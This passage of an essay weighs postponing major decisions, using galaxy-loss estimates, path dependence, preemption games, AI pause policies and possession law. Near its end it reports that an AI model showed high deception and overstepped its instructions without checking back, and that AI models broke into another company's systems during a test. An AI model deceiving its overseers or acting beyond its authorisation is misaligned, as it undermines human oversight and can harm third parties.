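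Discounting the future, even very slightly, makes the lost galaxies almost worthless. Even light leaving today would take practically forever to reach the ones that pass out of reach this year. On Ord's figures, light would take more than 60 billion years to reach the most distant tenth of reachable galaxies. A discount rate of one part in a billion a year would divide the value of anything that far in the future by about 10²⁶. People who discount have another reason to dislike delay, because it postpones every later benefit. At a rate of 1 per cent a year, postponing the whole future by a year reduces its present value by about 1 per cent, which is vastly more than one part in 5.5 billion.

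If only people already alive count, Bostrom's answer depends on whether any of them will live long enough to use the resources. If none will, the galaxies don't matter on this view, and extinction is bad mainly because it would cut an average of about 40 years from each life. But he thinks it would be overconfident to put the chance that some will live that long below about 1 per cent, and a small chance of living for billions of years might be worth a great deal. In that case, as in his 2026 models, people now alive have reason to hurry because they may die before the benefits arrive, while the galaxies lost in a human lifetime would make no difference to them.

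### Whether waiting makes resources go further

Sandberg and colleagues argue that a patient civilisation could get far more computation out of the same resources. Under Landauer's principle, erasing one bit of information at temperature T takes at least kT ln 2 of energy, where k is Boltzmann's constant. An advanced computer could avoid most erasures but would still have to erase its errors. It uses the least energy if it can release its heat somewhere cold, and the coldest place available will eventually be the background radiation left over from the Big Bang. That radiation is now 2.7 degrees above absolute zero and cools as space expands. In about 1.4 trillion years the temperature will stop falling, at about 2.7 × 10⁻³⁰ degrees, and each unit of energy will be enough for 10³⁰ times as many erasures as today. On these figures, using the mass of the Earth then could support more computation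 than burning the whole observable universe now.

Sandberg and colleagues call this waiting *aestivation*, the word for sleeping through a hot season, and suggest it as a reason why we see no aliens. The multiplier is an upper limit. Ord notes that it may be impossible to build hardware that works reliably at such temperatures. Sandberg and colleagues also mention that it might make sense to stop waiting at 10⁻⁸ degrees, in about 270 billion years, when the multiplier would be about 270 million.

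Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019) reply in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'* that a civilisation doesn't have to dump its waste into the background radiation. Today's universe is full of objects at different temperatures. An engine running between a hot object and a cold one can power the erasures and put the disorder they create into the cold one. The two objects can power a fixed number of erasures before their temperatures become equal, and that number doesn't depend on the temperature of the sky. Waiting therefore gains nothing until the civilisation controls all the matter it can reach and has used up every such temperature difference. Even then, a civilisation with matter to spare could trap some of the radiation in a box and use it as the cold object later.

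The rebuttal seems right about the universe as it is now, although Bennett and colleagues warn that their simple model leaves out features of an expanding universe that might undermine both arguments. Either way, the dispute gives no reason to postpone settling space. Sandberg and colleagues imagine a civilisation that expands first and waits afterwards, and Bennett and colleagues think the cooling sky gives it another reason to expand. A large multiplier would also apply to the galaxies people lose by setting out late, so the share they lose would be the same.

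### If dark energy is fading

These estimates assume that *dark energy*, the unknown cause of the universe's accelerating expansion, keeps a constant density. Cosmologists describe it by a number w, its pressure divided by its energy density, which is −1 if the density never changes. Ord explains that any constant value between −1 and −1/3 leads to roughly the same results. Above −1/3, there is no limit to how many galaxies people could eventually reach, and below −1, the expansion ends up tearing everything apart.

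Recent surveys suggest that w may be changing. In *Constraints on Dynamical Dark Energy from Multiple Probes*, Abbott, Adamow and colleagues (2026) combined the full Dark Energy Survey with other data and found a best fit of −0.82 today, with lower values in the past. This differs from a constant density by 3.0 standard deviations, a gap that chance alone would produce about once in 370 times. The gap ranged from 2.3 to 3.2 when they left out one kind of data at a time, and they call the evidence a "weak preference". *SPT-3G D1* (2026), an analysis of South Pole Telescope data, reports that two of the three main supernova samples now give a gap of less than 3 standard deviations when combined with other measurements. Some cosmologists are more confident. Catherine Heymans, the Astronomer Royal for Scotland, told Schilling (2026), in *Dark energy could be fading*, that she was "very convinced"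 that the universe may be expanding differently than expected.

If Abbott and colleagues' best-fit trend continued, w would pass −1/3 in roughly ten billion years. But their formula describes the past, and there is no strong reason to trust it that far ahead. *Relaxation Dark Energy* (2026) describes a model in which the acceleration ends. Light could then eventually reach any galaxy, so a delay would put none permanently out of reach, although their stars would keep burning in the meantime.

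The universe might also collapse. In the model that *The Lifespan of our Universe* (Luu, Qiu and Tye, 2025) fitted to earlier survey data, it stops expanding and collapses when it is 33 billion years old, about 19 billion years from now. *Principle of no paradoxical Universe* (2026) explains that this requires the density of dark energy to become negative, whereas it may only fall towards zero. Even if the universe does collapse then, a million-year delay would use up only about 0.005 per cent of the time remaining.

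### Quoting the total without the share

Waiting a million years would lose three million galaxies, or 0.02 per cent of the total. Advocates of haste can cite the first figure and advocates of patience the second, but which is more useful depends on what the delay achieves. The percentage is better if the delay would improve the whole future, for example by making extinction less likely, because the benefit and the loss both grow with the size of the future. If the delay achieves nothing, there is no benefit to set against the loss, so the small percentage doesn't justify it. For example, a committee that postpones a launch by a year because it failed to meet loses three galaxies and gains nothing in return.

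The Effective Altruism Forum's wiki entry *astronomical waste* notes that writers often use the phrase for the cost of never expanding into space, or of expanding badly, although Bostrom's paper was about the cost of expanding late. When they say that an asteroid strike would cause astronomical waste, they mean the loss of every galaxy we could have reached. Using that total for a million-year delay overstates the number of galaxies lost by a factor of about 5,500.

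## Check whether provisional arrangements will harden

A delay of ten years would put only a negligible share of the universe out of reach, but the rules people adopt for those years may last much longer than intended. Every postponement needs such rules because people still have to make decisions in the meantime. Suppose governments put off deciding who may settle other planets and set up an interim office to license launches for five years. Nobody thinks the office is ideal, but by the fifth year replacing it may take more effort than anyone is willing to make.

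### How a stopgap gains a hold

The economist W. Brian Arthur identified four reasons why an option can become more attractive as more people use it, which economists call *increasing returns*. *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics* (Pierson, 2000) applies them to institutions, and all four would apply to the interim office. Governments pay a lot to set it up, but each further licence costs little. Its staff and the launch companies learn how to work with it. Companies that follow the same rules can share insurers and inspectors, so each gains when others follow them too. If investors expect the office to survive, they will pay only for spacecraft that meet its requirements, which makes it more likely to survive.

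Pierson thinks it is misleading to attribute this kind of persistence to sunk costs, as people often do, because money already spent should not affect the next choice. Keeping an arrangement that nobody would choose from scratch can still be rational if changing it would sacrifice future benefits. A launch company's knowledge of the licensing rules, for example, saves it money every year and would become worthless if the rules changed.

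Some people, such as the office's staff and the companies that received the first licences, will also come to depend on it for income or influence. They have a reason to defend it even if everyone else would gain more by replacing it.

### Balls in an urn

A simple game shows how chance can settle an outcome early. An urn starts with one red ball and one blue ball. The player repeatedly draws a ball at random and puts it back with another of the same colour. Mathematicians call this a Pólya urn, and Pierson uses it to illustrate *path dependence*, the dependence of later outcomes on earlier and sometimes small events.

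At the start, every final share of red from 0 to 100 per cent is equally likely. The standard deviation, which measures how widely the possible shares spread around their average, is 1 ÷ √12, or about 0.29. Now suppose that the first 100 draws happen to split evenly, so that the urn holds 51 balls of each colour. The standard deviation of the final share is then

√(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 103) ≈ 0.05,

and red has about a 95 per cent chance of ending up with between 40 and 60 per cent.

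| Draws so far, evenly split | Standard deviation of the final red share | How far one more red ball moves the expected share |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.29 | 16.7 percentage points |
| 10 | 0.14 | 3.8 |
| 100 | 0.05 | 0.5 |
| 1,000 | 0.02 | 0.05 |

If the first 100 draws had instead left 80 red balls and 22 blue, the share of red would be at least as settled, though nobody chose it. Correcting the mix also takes more balls as the draws continue. After ten draws, someone who finds eight red balls and four blue can even them out by adding four blue. After a thousand draws, correcting the same proportions would take 334.

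### When one option drives out the other

Many real options cannot coexist as easily as red and blue balls in an urn. *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (Arthur, 1983) models two technologies, A and B, that compete for users. The users arrive one at a time in random order, and each picks whichever technology is worth more to them at that moment and keeps it. In the figures that the economic historian Puffert uses in *Path Dependence*, A is initially worth 10 and B is worth 8 to half the users, and the reverse is true for the other half. Each technology's value to everyone then rises by 0.1 whenever someone chooses it.

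At first people follow their own tastes, so A's lead over B rises or falls by one at random. Someone who prefers B gives up 2 by choosing A, and will do so once A's lead is worth more than that:

0.1 × lead > 2, or lead > 20.

From then on everyone chooses A, and its lead can only grow. B wins in the same way if it gets more than 20 ahead. One of them is certain to win, after about 440 users on average, but nobody can tell in advance which.

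An early subsidy does far more than a late one. If a government pays every user of B a subsidy of 1 from the outset, B wins once it is more than 10 users ahead, while A has to get more than 30 ahead. This raises B's chance of winning from 50 to 74 per cent. Once A leads by 100, the same subsidy is too small to change anyone's choice, because even people who naturally prefer B would otherwise get 8 more from A.

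The worse option can also win. Suppose option A is worth 10 to every user at first and gains 0.1 with each new user, while B starts at 4 and gains 0.3. The first user picks A, which makes A even more attractive to the second, and nobody ever tries B. After 90 users A is worth 19, but B would have been worth 31 with as many users. Arthur (1989), in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, adds that users who try to anticipate one another's choices can make the problem worse.

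None of this happens if an option becomes less attractive as more people use it, because, as Arthur shows, any lead it gains then corrects itself. Hydroelectric power, for example, gets more expensive as engineers use up the best dam sites, so buyers turn to something else.

### Why it is harder to change course in politics

The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis object that people can look ahead. If B is better in the long run, its owner can sell it at a loss to early users and recover the money later. Pierson thinks this argument has considerable merit for products. But nobody can patent a constitution or raise venture capital to write one, so there may be no owner with a reason to pay for the better option.

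Pierson expects increasing returns to be especially strong in politics. An employee with a bad boss can find another job, but a law binds everyone, including people who dislike it. Voters and officials find it hard to tell which part of a complicated system is failing. Those in office can use their power to rewrite the rules in their own favour, so a small advantage may become a large one. Politicians also face the drawbacks of a change straight away, while the benefits often arrive after they have left. In 1981 David Stockman, Ronald Reagan's budget director, declined to deal with the long-term finances of the US pension system because they were "some other guy's problem". Legislators often design an agency to be hard to change so that their opponents cannot take it over, then find that they cannot change it either.

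Pierson cites Theda Skocpol's research on American voluntary associations as evidence that political organisations persist. The research covered associations that had at some point enrolled more than 1 per cent of the population, or 0.5 per cent for groups open to only one sex. Of the 40 founded before 1900, 19 stayed above this level for at least fifty years. Some may have lasted simply because people still found them useful.

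Governments can sometimes force a switch that a market would never make. Pierson gives the example of Britain's move to metric units, where the main difficulty was getting everyone to change at the same time. He doubts that governments will often manage this when the change itself is expensive.

### The dispute over QWERTY

The QWERTY keyboard is the best-known example of a stopgap that lasted. In *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, David (1985) traces it to Christopher Sholes, a Milwaukee printer who rearranged the keys of an early typewriter to stop its typebars from jamming. At the start of the 1880s there were only about 5,000 QWERTY machines in the United States, and rival inventors were already finding other ways to prevent jams. But the people who introduced touch typing in the late 1880s used the QWERTY layout. Typists learned the layout that most offices had, which led more offices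 to buy machines with that layout. By the mid-1890s the industry was settling on QWERTY. It was getting cheaper for manufacturers to change their keys, while typists could not easily relearn theirs, so manufacturers adopted the layout typists already knew.

David also argued that the industry had chosen the wrong keyboard. He relied partly on wartime experiments by the US Navy, which suggested that retraining typists on a layout patented by August Dvorak would pay for itself within ten days. In *The Fable of the Keys* (1990), Liebowitz and Margolis found virtually no evidence that QWERTY is inferior. They describe the Navy's experiment in *Typing Errors*, a 1996 article in Reason magazine. The Navy retrained 14 typists on the Dvorak keyboard and gave 18 others further training on QWERTY, but it measured the two groups' progress differently, which cut the QWERTY group's recorded improvement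 by almost half. Dvorak was the Navy's leading expert on such studies and reportedly ran this one himself.

The critics are right that David overstated the loss. Puffert cites estimates that put Dvorak's advantage at between 2 and 10 per cent, and accepts that the cost of switching would outweigh the benefits. Kay (2013) argues in *Lock-in, path dependence, and the internationalization of QWERTY* that QWERTY and its national variants were highly efficient solutions to the problems their users faced. But Liebowitz and Margolis say less about how QWERTY won, and Puffert points out that they never addressed David's evidence about typing lessons. Most people still use a layout that became standard in the 1890s, even though the machines it was designed for are obsolete.

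For someone planning a postponement, the keyboard's longevity matters more than its quality. A provisional rule can be adequate and still take away a choice that people meant to keep open.

### Towns, bombs and railways

Two studies of cities seem to reach different conclusions about how much history matters. In *Portage and Path Dependence* (2012), Hoyt Bleakley and Jeffrey Lin studied American towns that grew up beside rapids, where boatmen had to unload their cargo and carry it overland. Canals and railways made this work unnecessary in the nineteenth century, but the towns did not shrink, and more than a century later people were still concentrated there.

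In *Bones, Bombs, and Break Points* (2002), Donald Davis and David Weinstein studied how Japanese cities recovered from Allied bombing in the Second World War. The bombing destroyed almost half the buildings in 66 cities, but most of the cities returned to their earlier relative sizes within about fifteen years. Davis and Weinstein concluded that geography largely determines which places become big. If early accidents had determined it, such a large shock should have permanently changed some cities' relative sizes.

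The two findings are easier to reconcile given what each change left in place. Bombs destroyed houses, but survivors still owned their land, the harbours remained, and people could expect their neighbours to come back. The river towns lost their original advantage only after traders had spent generations building businesses around it. On this reading, a short crisis is unlikely to dislodge an established arrangement, and a temporary advantage is more likely to have permanent effects if it lasts long enough for people to build on it.

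The history of railways helps show why some arrangements harden and others don't. In 1830 George Stephenson used a track width of 4 feet 8½ inches for the Liverpool and Manchester Railway because he was used to it from a mining tramway. More than half the world's railways now use it, though many engineers would prefer a wider one. North America had six widths in common use by the 1870s, but Puffert explains that companies merged or cooperated, and soon adopted a single standard once long-distance traffic grew. Spain's separate width became a more serious nuisance only as its economy grew closer to the rest of Europe's, and by then conversion would have cost about $5 billion.

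British railways kept using small, outdated coal wagons until after the Second World War. According to Peter Scott's research, as described by Puffert, modern wagons under the railways' control would have cut operating costs by about 56 per cent. But collieries owned many of the old wagons, and the law required the railways to carry them or pay high compensation. The railways would also have saved little until most of the wagons were modern. After the government nationalised the railways and the collieries, the old wagons were replaced quickly.

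These are only a few cases, and economists chose them because they were striking. They suggest that an arrangement is most likely to harden when many separate owners would have to change together, especially if the people who would pay for the change are not the ones who would benefit. The size the system has reached before anyone sees a need to change it also matters. Even a hardened arrangement can break down if it stops working. Farmers who relied on chemical pesticides, for example, have sometimes had to change their methods after pests became resistant.

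### Lock-in, and how it can build up

At the largest scale, the worry is *lock-in*. In *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022) apply the term to a feature of the world whose long-run outcome is notably uncertain before some moment and much less so afterwards, because far fewer possibilities still have a non-trivial chance. MacAskill adopts their definition in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025). Under this definition, nothing has to stay the same after lock-in. If one of two rival powers comes to dominate the world, its government may change many times, but some futures that were once likely may already be out of reach.

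There is no sharp line between lock-in and milder forms of path dependence. On average, the first 100 draws from the urn remove about 98 per cent of the variance in the final share. MacAskill expects events this century to remove about a third of the variance in the value of the future, mostly for reasons other than extinction or AI takeover.

Past rulers seldom managed anything so lasting. They died, their successors wanted different things, and foreign armies or new inventions upset their plans. MacAskill describes how technology might remove these obstacles. A government could train an AGI to enforce a constitution, store copies of it in several places, and use the original to check whether later versions had drifted from their purpose. Leaders might live indefinitely. People might choose the values of the beings who come after them, or fix their own beliefs so firmly that no evidence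 could change them. Once there was little left to invent, new technology would no longer disturb the established order. Outsiders would not disturb it either, if a single government ruled the world or if defence became much easier than attack.

Most of this technology does not exist, but a group seeking permanent power would not need all of it at the start. It could use a short period of entrenched power to secure a longer one, a process MacAskill calls *lock-in escape velocity*. A world government that is secure for ten years might use that time to become secure for another twenty, then use those twenty for another forty, and so on.

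Whether this works depends on how quickly the danger of losing power falls. Ten such terms, each twice as long as the one before, add up to 10,230 years. A government with a 10 per cent chance of falling in each term would have a 35 per cent chance of lasting that long. If it had a 10 per cent chance of falling in every decade, it would have almost no chance. If the danger started at 10 per cent and halved each term, the government would have about an 81 per cent chance of lasting forever.

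The point of no return could therefore come well before anyone has the means to rule permanently. In *Bootstrapping to viatopia*, MacAskill (2025) hopes that short pauses for reflection could lead to longer ones in the same way. But one reader replied that a series of ever longer provisional constitutions could itself end in lock-in.

### Feedback between people and chatbots

Beliefs can also harden without anyone intending it. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) investigates whether conversations with AI chatbots could cause this. Developers train chatbots partly on what people write and prefer, and people may then treat a chatbot's answer as an independent opinion. If the answer repeats their own view and they take it as new evidence, they count the same evidence twice.

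In their mathematical model, one AI system and N − 1 people try to estimate an unknown number. Everyone keeps taking new measurements, so they ought to approach the right answer. The AI system gives each person's reported belief a weight of λ₁, and each person gives the system's belief a weight of λ₂, where a weight of 1 means trusting it as much as their own. The group becomes confident in a wrong answer if

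(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂ > 1.

With 100 people, weights slightly above 0.1 are enough. Millions of users would not automatically meet this condition, because people tend to give each opinion less weight as the group grows.

Qiu and colleagues also used a language model to simulate 100 people with different opinions. They consulted an adviser that was supposed to be an expert but took its views from the group. On all four topics, including whether a falling population would be good for young people, the group ended up close to one extreme. The simulated people were told how far to trust the adviser, so this is only weak evidence about what real people would do.

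For evidence from real users, the researchers analysed a year of ChatGPT conversations involving about 167,000 people. They measured the variety of moral, political and religious concepts in the users' messages. Variety fell over the year among people using GPT-4 but rose among those using GPT-3.5. On the main measure, the trend turned downwards after each of the three model updates for which they had data. When they followed the most active 1 per cent of users and adjusted for other differences, all six measures of variety declined with the updates, but only two declines were statistically significant.

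It is hard to say how much of this is lock-in. People may write about a narrower range of subjects without changing their beliefs, or may use a new version of a chatbot for different tasks. Qiu and colleagues call their evidence preliminary and want randomised trials, which they think chatbot companies are best placed to run.

### Signs to look for

People can check whether a provisional arrangement is hardening while it is still worth changing. The cost of switching is the easiest sign to quantify. Suppose a better licensing system would be worth £200 million, and replacing the interim office would cost £50 million today, rising by 50 per cent a year. The cost will exceed the benefit after about three and a half years, so a review at the end of the fifth year will come too late. If officials repeat the estimate every year, they will find after three years that switching costs £169 million,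 and can still switch at a small gain.

Another sign is that more people depend on the arrangement. A reviewer can list those whose income or legal rights depend on the office and check how many have a say in renewing it. Rights to compensation need particular care, since they can make change more expensive, as they did for the coal wagons. Staff and licence holders will know the most about how the office works, so a reviewer who relies mainly on their advice will probably hear that it works well.

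A fall in the number of systems in use is harder to interpret. At the start, several countries may license launches in different ways, and engineers may design spacecraft for more than one system. If only one system is left after five years, few people will know how to run anything else, but the others may have disappeared because they were worse. Harvard's new employees could choose a health plan regardless of what their colleagues had, so their choices were a fair test of the old plan. But newcomers to a shared standard will join the majority whatever they think of it, so a reviewer should ask which system they would choose if everyone else could switch at the same time.

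## Check whether rivals will act first

A government that reviews its interim rules every year can still lose the choice to another government that never adopted any. Waiting keeps the decision open only if everyone able to act waits, because otherwise whoever is least willing to wait will make it.

### Two towns and one dam site

Two towns are on opposite sides of a river with room for one dam. As with the earlier dam, building at once is worth £20 million on average, and building after a perfect report from geologists is worth £50 million. If both towns want to build at the same time, a coin toss decides which gets the site. Each therefore expects £25 million if both wait for the report and £10 million if both build at once. The last column of the table shows what changes if the builder takes water from the other town's farms, costing that town £40 million.

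| One town's choice | The other's choice | Payoff to the first, no damage to farms (£m) | Payoff to the first, with damage to farms (£m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | Wait | 25 | 15 |
| Build now | Wait | 20 | 20 |
| Wait | Build now | 0 | −40 |
| Build now | Build now | 10 | −10 |

When the farms' water is at stake, each town does better to build now whatever the other does, since 20 beats 15 and −10 beats −40. So both rush, and each expects to lose £10 million when it could have gained £15 million by waiting. When the farms are safe, each town does best to do what the other does. If p is the chance that the other town waits, a town should wait when

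25p > 20p + 10(1 − p), or p > 2/3.

In a *preemption game*, each side may act early to stop the other from getting there first. In *Preemption and Rent Equalization in the Adoption of New Technology*, Fudenberg and Tirole (1985) studied firms choosing when to adopt an invention. They found that if the gain from going first is small enough, the firms can both wait until the date that suits them best. With two firms and a larger gain, the threat of being beaten removes the leader's advantage. Suppose launching first earns £2 million for each year of preparation, up to ten years, and going second is worth £6 million. If one firm plans to launch in year ten, the other gains by launching in year nine, so the first does better to launch in year eight. The launch date keeps moving earlier until year three, when going first is also worth only £6 million.

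Waiting is worth less when there are more rivals. A town with no rivals gains £30 million by waiting for the report. With one rival and no damage to farms, a town gains only £5 million more if both wait than if it builds alone. With two rivals, each town's share of the £50 million is less than £17 million, so at least one town will build at once. In a 2002 model of investment by the economist Steven Grenadier, competition similarly removed most of the value of waiting, and firms invested almost as soon as a project would break even.

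### When everyone waits for someone else

Several deciders can also wait too long. Suppose the two towns have separate sites on the same kind of rock, and neither dam affects the other town. Whoever builds first will show both of them whether the rock leaks. Going first is worth £20 million and going second is worth £50 million, though each year of delay reduces these values by 5 per cent. Each town would like the other to go first. If they behave alike, each will build in any given year with a probability h that makes building now worth the same as waiting another year:

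20 = 0.95 × (50h + 20(1 − h)), so h ≈ 3.5%.

On average, more than 13 years pass before either town builds, and each can expect only £20 million, the same as if it had built at once. If they had tossed a coin to decide who went first, each could have expected about £34 million.

People also learn from what others choose, before anyone sees the results. In *Information Cascades and Social Learning*, Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues (2021) describe a model in which people decide one after another. Each has some private evidence and can see earlier choices, but not the evidence behind them. If the first two people make the same choice, the third should copy them even if her own evidence points the other way. The fourth person then learns nothing new from her choice, so everyone after her copies too. If each person's evidence is right 70 per cent of the time, the group settles on the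 wrong choice in about a quarter of cases, however large it is.

If two governments decline to launch a settlement, they could lead all the others to decline, even if the combined evidence from all their scientists favoured going ahead. Bikhchandani and colleagues cite patients who refused good kidneys because earlier patients in the queue had refused them. A little new evidence can overturn this kind of agreement, so a long shared wait may end in a sudden rush to act.

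Developers of advanced AI have some reason to let others go first, because they can learn from a competitor's accidents. But they couldn't learn from an accident that killed everyone, and for now the pressure to compete seems stronger than the incentive to wait.

### Restraint by single companies

Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, once promised to pause development alone if necessary. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the company's original safety policy committed it to stop if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Anthropic replaced this policy in February 2026. According to Semafor, one executive said it made no sense to make such commitments alone if competitors were "blazing ahead".

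Anthropic argues in the current version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that if one developer pauses while others carry on, the developers with the weakest protections will set the pace, and the careful one will lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic says this situation "has not yet arisen" but looks likely enough to prepare for. It has kept some commitments that apply only when it can be confident that competitors are taking the same precautions. Similarly, OpenAI may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards (Fortune, 2025).

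OpenAI nevertheless slowed down on its own twice in 2026. In July, during a test, its models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. Early evidence then suggested that its next model, Astra, might be capable of very serious cyberattacks. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in one kind of training for models it meant to release. In mid-August its largest planned training run was still on hold. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) called this perhaps the first public case of a leading company slowing a model because of cyber concerns. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September.

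On 28 September, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. Ray (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* that the model showed high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond what it was asked to do without checking back. Eight weeks later, MacRumors (2026) reported that a version of its successor, GPT-6.2 Sol, was reaching ChatGPT users.

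A company can evidently hold back for a few weeks and remain competitive, but this is weak evidence about whether it could do so for several years. Competitors could also see that OpenAI had not released the model, though they could not verify its claim that it had paused training.

### How a pause can backfire

In his 2026 paper on timing, Bostrom lists fourteen ways a pause in AI, or a campaign for one, could do harm. Several apply when the pause does not bind everyone. Developers may continue in secret, or the work may shift to less scrupulous companies and less cooperative states. An exemption for national security may push AI into the military, with less public oversight and perhaps less competent safety work. Countries that sign an agreement may cheat, or start a conflict by accusing one another of cheating. Even an unsuccessful campaign may persuade governments that the technology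 is worth racing for.

Other dangers come from enforcing a pause too well or for too long. Governments may build controls that make the world more totalitarian, and a short moratorium may turn into a permanent ban. A pause could also cause a recession and make people see the world as a fight over limited resources. If chips and algorithms keep improving in the meantime, AI may advance very rapidly once the pause ends, before anyone has practice living with weaker systems. Eventually a dangerous model might run on an ordinary computer, where nobody could control it.

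A pause that comes too early may look pointless and make people less willing to accept a later one that would help. Warnings can discredit the people who give them if no catastrophe follows. Poor regulation may add paperwork without reducing the danger. Some campaigners may turn to violence, and AI companies may unite to defend themselves and sideline safety researchers.

Bostrom gives no probabilities for any of this, and he accepts that even a failed campaign might bring more money for safety research. Measures against one danger can increase another. For example, stricter inspection makes cheating harder but requires a stronger enforcement apparatus. The list is therefore most useful for comparing particular proposals.

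### A proposal to wait until 2040

The most detailed recent proposal for a delay is *AI 2040*, a scenario published in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a non-profit research group. In it, the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. They let AI reach about the level of the best human experts by the mid-2030s, then pause and use those systems to work on safety. The group calls this "Plan A" and presents it as a recommendation, not a prediction.

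The two governments would not need to trust each other. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), they would jointly control the supply of new AI chips, which only a few factories can make, and move existing chips to data centres that each side could inspect. The project estimates that they could trace 98.5 per cent of existing chips. A government that hid the rest would need more than a decade to build an AI system that gave it a decisive advantage. That is one reason for the plan to finish within a decade or two. Another is that agreements break down. New START, the last nuclear arms treaty between the United States and Russia, expired in 2026, and the nuclear deal with Iran lasted barely two years.

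The project also includes a plan in case the agreement fails. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of its authors, told Rodriguez and Cox (2026) that countries returning to a race might have ten or even a hundred times as much computing power as when they stopped, so the race would be much faster. Under the plan, countries would therefore destroy the data centres they had built since the deal. The authors put the chance that anything like Plan A happens at between 5 and 20 per cent. Even if it does, Kokotajlo sees roughly a 15 per cent chance of total catastrophe.

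Politics may be a bigger obstacle than inspection. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, points out that China would gain access to American algorithms and time to catch up, the concessions Washington is least likely to make. A deal that preserved a decisive American lead would look to Beijing like containment. The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) has the same difficulty. The paper accepts that the treaty would give up the American lead and that inspections might leak secrets, but argues that a race would be worse.

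There may also be too little time. The inspection equipment would take one or two years to develop, and in a November 2026 update the AI Futures Project expects an *intelligence explosion* in 2027, in which AI rapidly speeds up its own development. Kokotajlo also suggests smaller steps, such as requiring companies to use 80 per cent of their computing power to serve customers, leaving 20 per cent for research.

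Others want international rules but don't propose a date. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (2026), Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, asked for shared standards on when development should slow or stop. In a statement on 30 November 2026, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. Britain plans to use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek an agreement on human oversight, disclosure of risks and independent checks. Neither proposal is binding yet.

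### Whether expecting a race creates one

The two towns show when each side of this dispute is right. If the other town will build whatever happens, waiting only gives it the site. Anthropic's argument against pausing unilaterally follows the same reasoning, as does the case for staying ahead of China. In an essay on AI leadership in 2028, Anthropic argues that the United States and its allies could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by enforcing export controls and stopping Chinese companies from copying their models. It adds that this lead would help them engage with Chinese experts on safety.

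But when the farms are safe, each town rushes only if it thinks there is at least a one-in-three chance that the other will. Officials who keep saying that a race is inevitable may make each side think the other is more likely to rush, and so help cause a race. The leader may also be helping its rivals advance. Kokotajlo thinks that slowing American AI would slow Chinese AI too, because Chinese developers rely heavily on American advances.

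In the case with damage to the farms, the towns would have to change the payoffs. More trust would not be enough, because each town would gain by building even if it were certain that the other would wait. If the builder had to pay the other town £40 million for its water, building at once would be worth −£20 million, and each would wait whatever it expected the other to do. Agreeing in advance to share the gains could have a similar effect.

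### How far a lead can stretch

Whether a leader can wait without being overtaken depends partly on how far ahead it is. In one of Bostrom's scenarios, the best pause for a finished system with a 20 per cent launch risk was 1.3 years. A 24-month lead would cover that pause, but a 12-month lead would not. If rivals depended on the leader's work and so moved at half their usual speed while it paused, even a 12-month lead would last two years.

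It also matters whether being first gives a lasting advantage. Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues show in *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* that a tiny head start can sometimes make rivals give up, depending on whether a follower can leap ahead of the leader. A leader whose rivals have given up can slow down. If rivals can quickly copy what the leader builds, its lead is less secure, but it also gains less by hurrying.

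Inspection helps most when each side would wait if it knew the other was waiting. Large data centres are hard to hide, so inspectors might give both sides enough confidence to wait. A leader also risks less by waiting if it can still stop a rival that goes ahead, for example by cutting off its supply of chips. But if the rival could use its new system to stop everyone else, a single breach might end the others' chance to decide.

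### Guessing what a rival will do

People often get this check wrong by assuming, without looking for evidence, that a rival is racing. Suppose the farms are safe and one town builds early because it wrongly expects the other to. It gets £20 million instead of £25 million, while its neighbour gets nothing and learns not to wait next time. Useful evidence includes what a rival is spending and building, and whether it has kept earlier promises when it could have gained by breaking them.

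The opposite mistake is to assume that a pause binds everyone. A town that waits because its neighbour has promised to wait will lose £40 million if the neighbour breaks the promise and takes its water, compared with an expected loss of £10 million if both rush. Anyone proposing a pause can list everyone who could take the step, cross off those who can be both inspected and stopped, and estimate how long the rest would need. In Plan A, the rest are whoever holds the missing 1.5 per cent of chips. If the estimate that they would need more than a decade is too high, the date of 2040 is too late.

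## Check whether possession during the wait will settle ownership

Rivals can agree to postpone deciding who owns something while one of them controls it. This control is called *de facto possession*. If it lasts long enough, courts and other countries tend to treat the possessor as the owner, which may settle the question the rivals postponed.

An English property company, J. A. Pye, lost 23 hectares of Berkshire farmland in this way. A neighbouring family, the Grahams, had grazed animals there under an agreement that ended in 1983. Pye refused to renew the agreement because it hoped to get planning permission and wanted to keep the land free. The Grahams kept using the fields, and Pye took no action to remove them for more than twelve years. In 2002 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, ruled that Pye had lost the land. The company valued it at over £10 million and received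 no compensation.

### How control turns into ownership

When nobody owns a thing, the law usually gives it to whoever takes it first, under the rule of *first possession*. Judges then have to decide what counts as taking. In 1805 a New York court awarded a fox to the man who killed it rather than the man who had chased it with hounds, because chasing an animal is not the same as possessing it. Since the eighteenth century, international lawyers have increasingly insisted that claims to territory require *effective occupation*. A government must govern the territory, for example by collecting taxes or keeping order, rather than just plant a flag there.

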